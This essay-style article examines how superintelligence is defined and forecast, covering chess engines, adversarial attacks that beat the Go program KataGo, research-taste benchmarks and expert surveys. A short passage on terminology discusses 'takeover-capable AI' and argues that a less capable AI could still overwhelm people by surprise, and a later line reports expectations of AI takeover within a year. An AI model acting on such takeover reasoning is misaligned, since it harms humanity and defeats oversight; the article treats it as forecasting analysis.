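For AI research, the model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% chooses experiments 3.7 times as well as the median one, and that each further step of the same size multiplies this by 3.7 again. A superintelligent AI researcher would then be about 14 times as good as the top human researcher (3.7²). People could check this figure once such a system existed, but the human data don't show that the multiplication continues so far beyond the best person.

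### A chess engine

A modern chess engine is superhuman at chess by all of these standards, unless its human opponent may also use an engine. It isn't a superintelligence by any of them, because it can only play chess. It is less clear whether its lead at chess is large enough for superintelligence.

The highest human rating is 2882, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. If a 2500 player is the median professional, doubling the best human's lead gives

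2882 + 2 × (2882 − 2500) = 3646.

The best engines are rated above 3600, so they are close to this threshold. But if an ordinary person with years of chess training would reach only 2000, the threshold rises to 4646. No engine is near that, and perhaps no player could be, since the best engines may already play almost perfectly. (The AI Futures Project would use ranks here, not Elo points.)

A general difficulty with defining superintelligence by a large lead over humans is that even a perfect system can't be far ahead at tasks the best humans already do almost perfectly. If many jobs consist mainly of such tasks, a system could do all of those jobs as well as possible and still not qualify as superintelligent.

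### The mathematics systems of autumn 2026

The systems that produced the autumn's proofs achieved results that no person had. Genewein and colleagues mention several of these results, along with an AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and one that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes. But they describe current models as superhuman in many respects and not yet general enough. These systems do not meet most of the definitions, because AI still falls short of good professionals at some tasks that are hard to grade.

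In mathematics alone, whether the systems count as superhuman depends on which humans they are compared with. They proved statements that the best individual mathematicians had failed to prove, which is enough for most uses of "superhuman". It is harder to say whether they would beat tens of thousands of experts working for a decade. OpenAI's agents were easily fast enough, since they solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, about a thousandth of that time. But nobody has ever organised 30,000 mathematicians to work on one problem for ten years, and such a group might have solved it too.

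### A large team of expert-level agents

The definitions disagree most about a hypothetical company that runs 30,000 AI agents. Each agent is as good as a typical expert in every field, but no better, and works at ten times human speed.

| Definition | Is the team a superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Unclear | It must also win at work that it can't divide |
| Bostrom in 1998 | Unclear | A group may not be a single intellect |
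| Bostrom's collective form | Probably | It could vastly outperform any existing organisation in many fields |
| Chalmers | No | It gains only speed and numbers |
| Morris and colleagues | No, if we judge each agent | No agent is better than every human |
| AI Futures Project | Probably not | Its work may be no better than the best human's |
| Genewein and colleagues | Probably | It equals 30,000 experts, but is faster and has newer tools |
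| Thompson | Yes | Expert level in practically every field is enough |
| The 2025 Senate bill | Probably | It matches people at most tasks, though it must also meet the conditions on autonomy and self-modification |

Bostrom's 1998 objection to companies is weaker for a team like this, because one agent could speak for all of them in real time. The objection about work that can't be divided is more serious. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after advice from strong young players. A team of typical experts might also lose to the best human at chess, poetry or anything else where one excellent idea matters more than many good ones.

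Genewein and colleagues say that even a single system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, at an unnamed level between their definitions of AGI and ASI. This level may be the most important in practice, since whoever can build one expert-level agent can usually run thousands.

### Winning on average and losing to one opponent

A system can beat nearly everyone and still lose to an opponent that has found its weakness. KataGo, a freely available Go program, is far stronger than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat it, and that program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring.

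People can use the trick as well. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, used it without computer help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo.

The second program beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. KataGo, in turn, beats amateurs who don't know the trick. No set of Elo ratings can reproduce this circle, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

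An average can hide such a weakness almost completely. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against people who don't know the trick, and one in 15 against people who do. If a share x of its opponents know it, KataGo's average is

0.999 × (1 − x) + 0.067 × x.

When 1% of its opponents know the trick, KataGo still wins 99% of its games. It wins most of its games until more than half of its opponents know the trick.

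The weakness has been hard to remove. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence, including extra training against the attack. Some stopped the known versions of the attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Most definitions of superintelligence leave open whether a system must outperform people on average or in the worst case. A hospital that wants more correct diagnoses cares mostly about the average, but a bank that uses AI to stop fraud has to care about the worst case, because criminals will look for a method that works and repeat it. Genewein and colleagues require a system that "reliably" outperforms people, and Good's phrase "any man however clever" could include someone who is clever only at finding tricks. KataGo would not meet either standard, even at Go, if its human opponents were allowed to study it first.

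### How the word has loosened

Good, Bostrom and Chalmers all described something far beyond the best human minds, but companies now use "superintelligence" as a brand. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their goals. Microsoft called its announcement about diagnosis *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, although Morris and colleagues would class a system for a single field as narrow. In 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term alone no longer made clear whether he meant a chatbot or a machine more intelligent than everyone on Earth.

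Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, a claim that can raise a company's value or trigger regulation. The same is true of superintelligence. A company has reason to prefer a low bar if it wants to impress investors, or a high one if it wants to avoid a ban.

Some people who worry about AI taking over have given the old meaning a new name, and now say "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that is overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole. They argue that researchers also need a word for moderately superhuman systems, and that a clumsy term is more likely to keep its meaning because nobody wants to use it casually.

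Others are reluctant to give up the plain word. They say that until recently hardly anyone used it for systems that beat most people at some tasks, a standard that even a calculator would meet. Another objection is that whether an AI can overwhelm us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. An AI less capable than humanity as a whole might still win if it acted by surprise or if people used only a fraction of their power against it.

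One proposed alternative, "takeover-capable AI", describes the danger more directly. But it doesn't measure intelligence, because if governments and companies improved their security, a system could stop being takeover-capable without changing.

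## How the assumed scale changes forecasts of superintelligence

To estimate how long AI will take to pass from the weakest human performance to the best, a forecaster needs the width of the human range and the speed of AI progress:

time inside the human range = width / speed.

In chess, the human range was about 2,100 Elo points wide and programs gained about 43 points a year, a rate at which crossing the range takes 49 years. On the scale to which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups, average humans and top performers are about 4 units apart. AI improving at 0.55 units a year would cross that distance in a little over seven years.

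People who think the human range of intelligence is narrow usually expect AI to go from failing at most jobs to outdoing everyone at them with little warning, before governments have time to react. Those who think the range is wide expect several years in which everyone can see AI doing some jobs well and others badly.

Both conclusions depend on speed as well as width. AI would need four years to cross a range of 1 unit at a quarter of a unit a year, and also four years to cross a range of 4 units at 1 unit a year. The speed may also change on the way, because AI can help with AI research. If it starts at 0.55 units a year and doubles every year, the distance AI covers in t years is

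0.55 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2.

| Width of the range | Time at constant speed | Time if the speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 4 units | 7.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 8 units | 14.5 years | 3.5 years |

If AI improves at a constant speed, it takes twice as long to cross a human range that is twice as wide. If its speed doubles every year, widening the range from 4 units to 8 adds less than a year. Someone who expects acceleration can therefore believe the human range is very wide and still expect little warning before AI surpasses it. If progress slowed enough, AI could take decades to cross even a narrow range.

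Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024, but has been two to three times as fast since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

### Yudkowsky's diagram and language models

Yudkowsky's diagram puts the chimpanzee much further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from Einstein. Language models offer a rough test of this. Suppose that GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was at about the level of a chimpanzee, and that GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was at or above the level of the village idiot. The first step then took about 4.1 years. If it was k times as long as the step from village idiot to Einstein, and the speed stayed the same, an AI at Einstein's level should have followed

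4.1 / k years

after GPT-4. If k is 4, that AI was due in spring 2024. If k is 20, it was due within eleven weeks of GPT-4.

The strongest case that an AI has reached or passed Einstein's level comes from mathematics, where OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4. This makes k about 1.2, meaning that even in the subject where AI has done best, the step from chimpanzee to village idiot took only about 1.2 times as long as the step from village idiot to Einstein.

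Adjusting for the change in speed makes the diagram look less accurate. If progress ran at normal speed before September 2024 and at two to three times that speed afterwards, the 3.5 years are equivalent to 5.5 to 7.5 years at normal speed. The human range would then be 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide as the step before it, but in the diagram it is much narrower. This calculation assumes that progress before 2022 also ran at normal speed and that a language model can sensibly be compared with a chimpanzee.

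Many defenders of the diagram reject that comparison, arguing that GPT-4 was far below the village idiot at most of what a village idiot uses his brain for, such as finding his way around a town or carrying out a plan that takes weeks. If so, AI had not yet entered the human range in 2023, and the test started too early. This is a reasonable objection, but it makes the diagram much less useful for forecasting, because an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis while still counting as below the village idiot.

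Another reply is that language models learned mostly from human writing, which pulled them towards the level of the people who wrote it. An AI that learned in some other way might have spent less time near that level. Later developments fit this explanation. Developers trained models on problems with checkable answers, and AI went furthest beyond humans in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But the explanation also implies that the time AI spends near human level depends on the source of its training data, which the diagram doesn't show.

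A third explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. An AI far below human level at a task gets most of its results from the parts it does best, but near the top of the human range it is limited by the part it does worst. For example, an AI research assistant that codes very well but can't tell a chance result from a real discovery will overtake a beginner quickly, but may then need years to overtake a professor. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and probably similar weaknesses, so the speed at which evolution went from one to the other may be a poor guide to AI progress.

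In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-4 was staying near human level for longer than he had pictured. He said it had been much easier to imagine an AI with every ability than one with only some of them. The diagram failed as a guide to timing. Chess, where AI took half a century to cross the human range, was no better a guide, since AI crossed that range in mathematics in a few years.

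### Diminishing returns

How fast AI improves beyond the human range matters more for superintelligence than how long it takes to cross that range. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that we should not expect self-improving AI to keep accelerating until it is far beyond us. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a single slow part of the research process can hold up the rest, and that enormous increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

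Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 Elo points to a chess program. A thousandfold increase then adds 600 points, which looks like a modest return, but it also multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 32. Thorstad's opponents have the same difficulty, because a claim that intelligence will accelerate also requires a unit of measurement.

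Research output avoids some of this difficulty, since we can ask how much computing a developer needs to reach the same result. Here the usual reply to Thorstad is that better AI also means more and better researchers. In a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with computing power fixed, let S be the efficiency of AI software. Then

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β),

where β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and m measures how much better the AI researchers become. Diminishing returns make β greater than zero, but progress still accelerates if m is larger than β.

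Each doubling of S takes about 15% longer than the last if m is 0.2 below β, and about 13% less time if m is 0.2 above β. In the second case, if the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take less than seven more years, until some physical limit intervenes. Thorstad's evidence about chips is good evidence that β is positive, but we can't use it to tell whether m or β is larger, because human researchers don't become more capable each time someone improves a chip.

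### Research taste beyond the human range

In the AI Futures Model, m depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The model's factor of 3.7 between the median researcher and the top 0.1% covers about three standard deviations. With the median set at 1, taste at nine standard deviations is

3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 ≈ 50.

The human figures at zero and three standard deviations fit other rules equally well. If each step of three standard deviations added 2.7 instead of multiplying by 3.7, research taste at nine standard deviations would be about 9. An AI company would get more than five times as much from its experiments under the multiplying rule as under the adding rule, although both rules give the same values for the median researcher and the top 0.1%.

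Nobody has observed such a range. On a bell curve, about one person in 9 × 10^18 is nine or more standard deviations above the median, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. The AI Futures Project can cite a survey in which 12 people's answers suggested that taste grows at a fairly steady percentage rate between the median researcher and the best, but this is weak evidence even within the human range. The project also builds in a limit, so that taste eventually grows more slowly than the simple rule implies, but the height of the limit is another guess.

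### TasteVal

In October 2026, experiments could compare AI systems' taste with that of human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing which documents to train a language model on. The system under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill couldn't decide the outcome. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

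Twenty-four experts attempted the problems, at least two to a problem, with the same coding assistant and budget. The best attempt on each problem was the human baseline. If an AI reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours and the expert needed 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the best models, the multiplier had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

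A different measure of the same runs gives a very different picture. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, counting a weak starting solution as 0 and the best expert's result as 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. This number has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no significant acceleration. If both trends continued, an AI would be 50 times as good as the expert baseline about 13 months after Opus 5.5 by the first measure, and more than six and a half years after it by the second. (On some problems a final score of 50 may be impossible, because the data set a limit.)

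The compute multiplier is closer to the AI Futures Model's definition of taste, which treats better taste as equivalent to more research effort. The results show that AI can be somewhat better than the best of a few experts, but they don't show what happens at nine standard deviations. A sample of 24 people is also too small to show how rare an equally good human would be.

The benchmark also leaves out part of what makes a good researcher. It didn't test whether the models could pick a problem worth solving, and the problems it gave them came with fast, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. None of the 540 final AI solutions contained an idea that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' solutions, so this result reflects the problems, or the 40-hour budgets, more than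 a human advantage.

Choosing between research projects seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement among humans was 77%. The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the projects would have succeeded, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts even when its judgment was better.

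Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, using the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August. The probability that improving taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the skills they didn't measure improve equally fast. Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues also helped design the benchmark, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent check on their model.

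A second calculation in the same paper supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. In an economic model of AI research, the measured improvement in taste is usually enough to sustain progress if AI directs all the work. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, that improvement is enough only under optimistic assumptions, and it is never enough once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

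### From research to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher is a superintelligence only if its ability carries over to other work. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace a company's best researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

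Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. A model that was so wrong so recently is a weak basis for a precise date, although its error was to underestimate the speed-up.

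Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings cover only AI research. People who expect superintelligence later often think that AI will need data from other fields, which researchers can't collect just by improving software. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

Forecasts of superintelligence differ partly because they assume different scales. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability underlies most tasks, an AI that surpasses the best AI researchers should soon surpass the best lawyers and managers too. In its "contingent" world, AI may have to cross a separate human range for each ability. We can't tell from benchmark scores which world we are in, so we can't use them to predict how soon AI will surpass the best lawyers and managers after it surpasses the best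 AI researchers.

### What experts expect

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, is one of the few surveys that directly cover the step beyond human level. They asked 170 experts how likely superintelligence was within a given time after AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30. Most of the experts evidently didn't expect AI to surpass Einstein soon after reaching that level, but they may have assumed a wide human range or just expected research to be slow.

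In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and about half of those asked thought it had at least a roughly even chance of being correct. The forecasts also depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

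A more recent panel gave similar dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that could outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

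The panel also rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave an average probability of 11% to the top level, which covers events comparable to the rise of humans. This was the survey question closest to the idea of another jump like the one from chimpanzee to human, but it was about AI's effects rather than its intelligence.

These forecasts came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and the panel may have expected progress to be too slow in any case. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. By November 2026, METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success may already have corresponded to a horizon of about seven hours at 80%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI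 experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Experts' reasons for disagreeing are clearer from interviews than from surveys. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole.

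Some of the disagreement in those interviews is about the scale. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that models tend to learn what is typical. On this view, the gap between average and great researchers is large, and an AI could match an average researcher long before it had a great idea.

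However, someone's view of the scale doesn't always predict their view of timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who in 2018 argued against a sudden jump, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These views are compatible because progress can be both gradual and fast.

None of these surveys asked how wide the human range is. Forecasters could show how wide they think it is, without using the word "intelligence", by estimating when AI will match a beginner, a typical professional and the best person in the world at the same kind of work, such as writing legal briefs. Two forecasters may agree on the first date even if one expects the last two to be weeks apart and the other expects them to be ten years apart.
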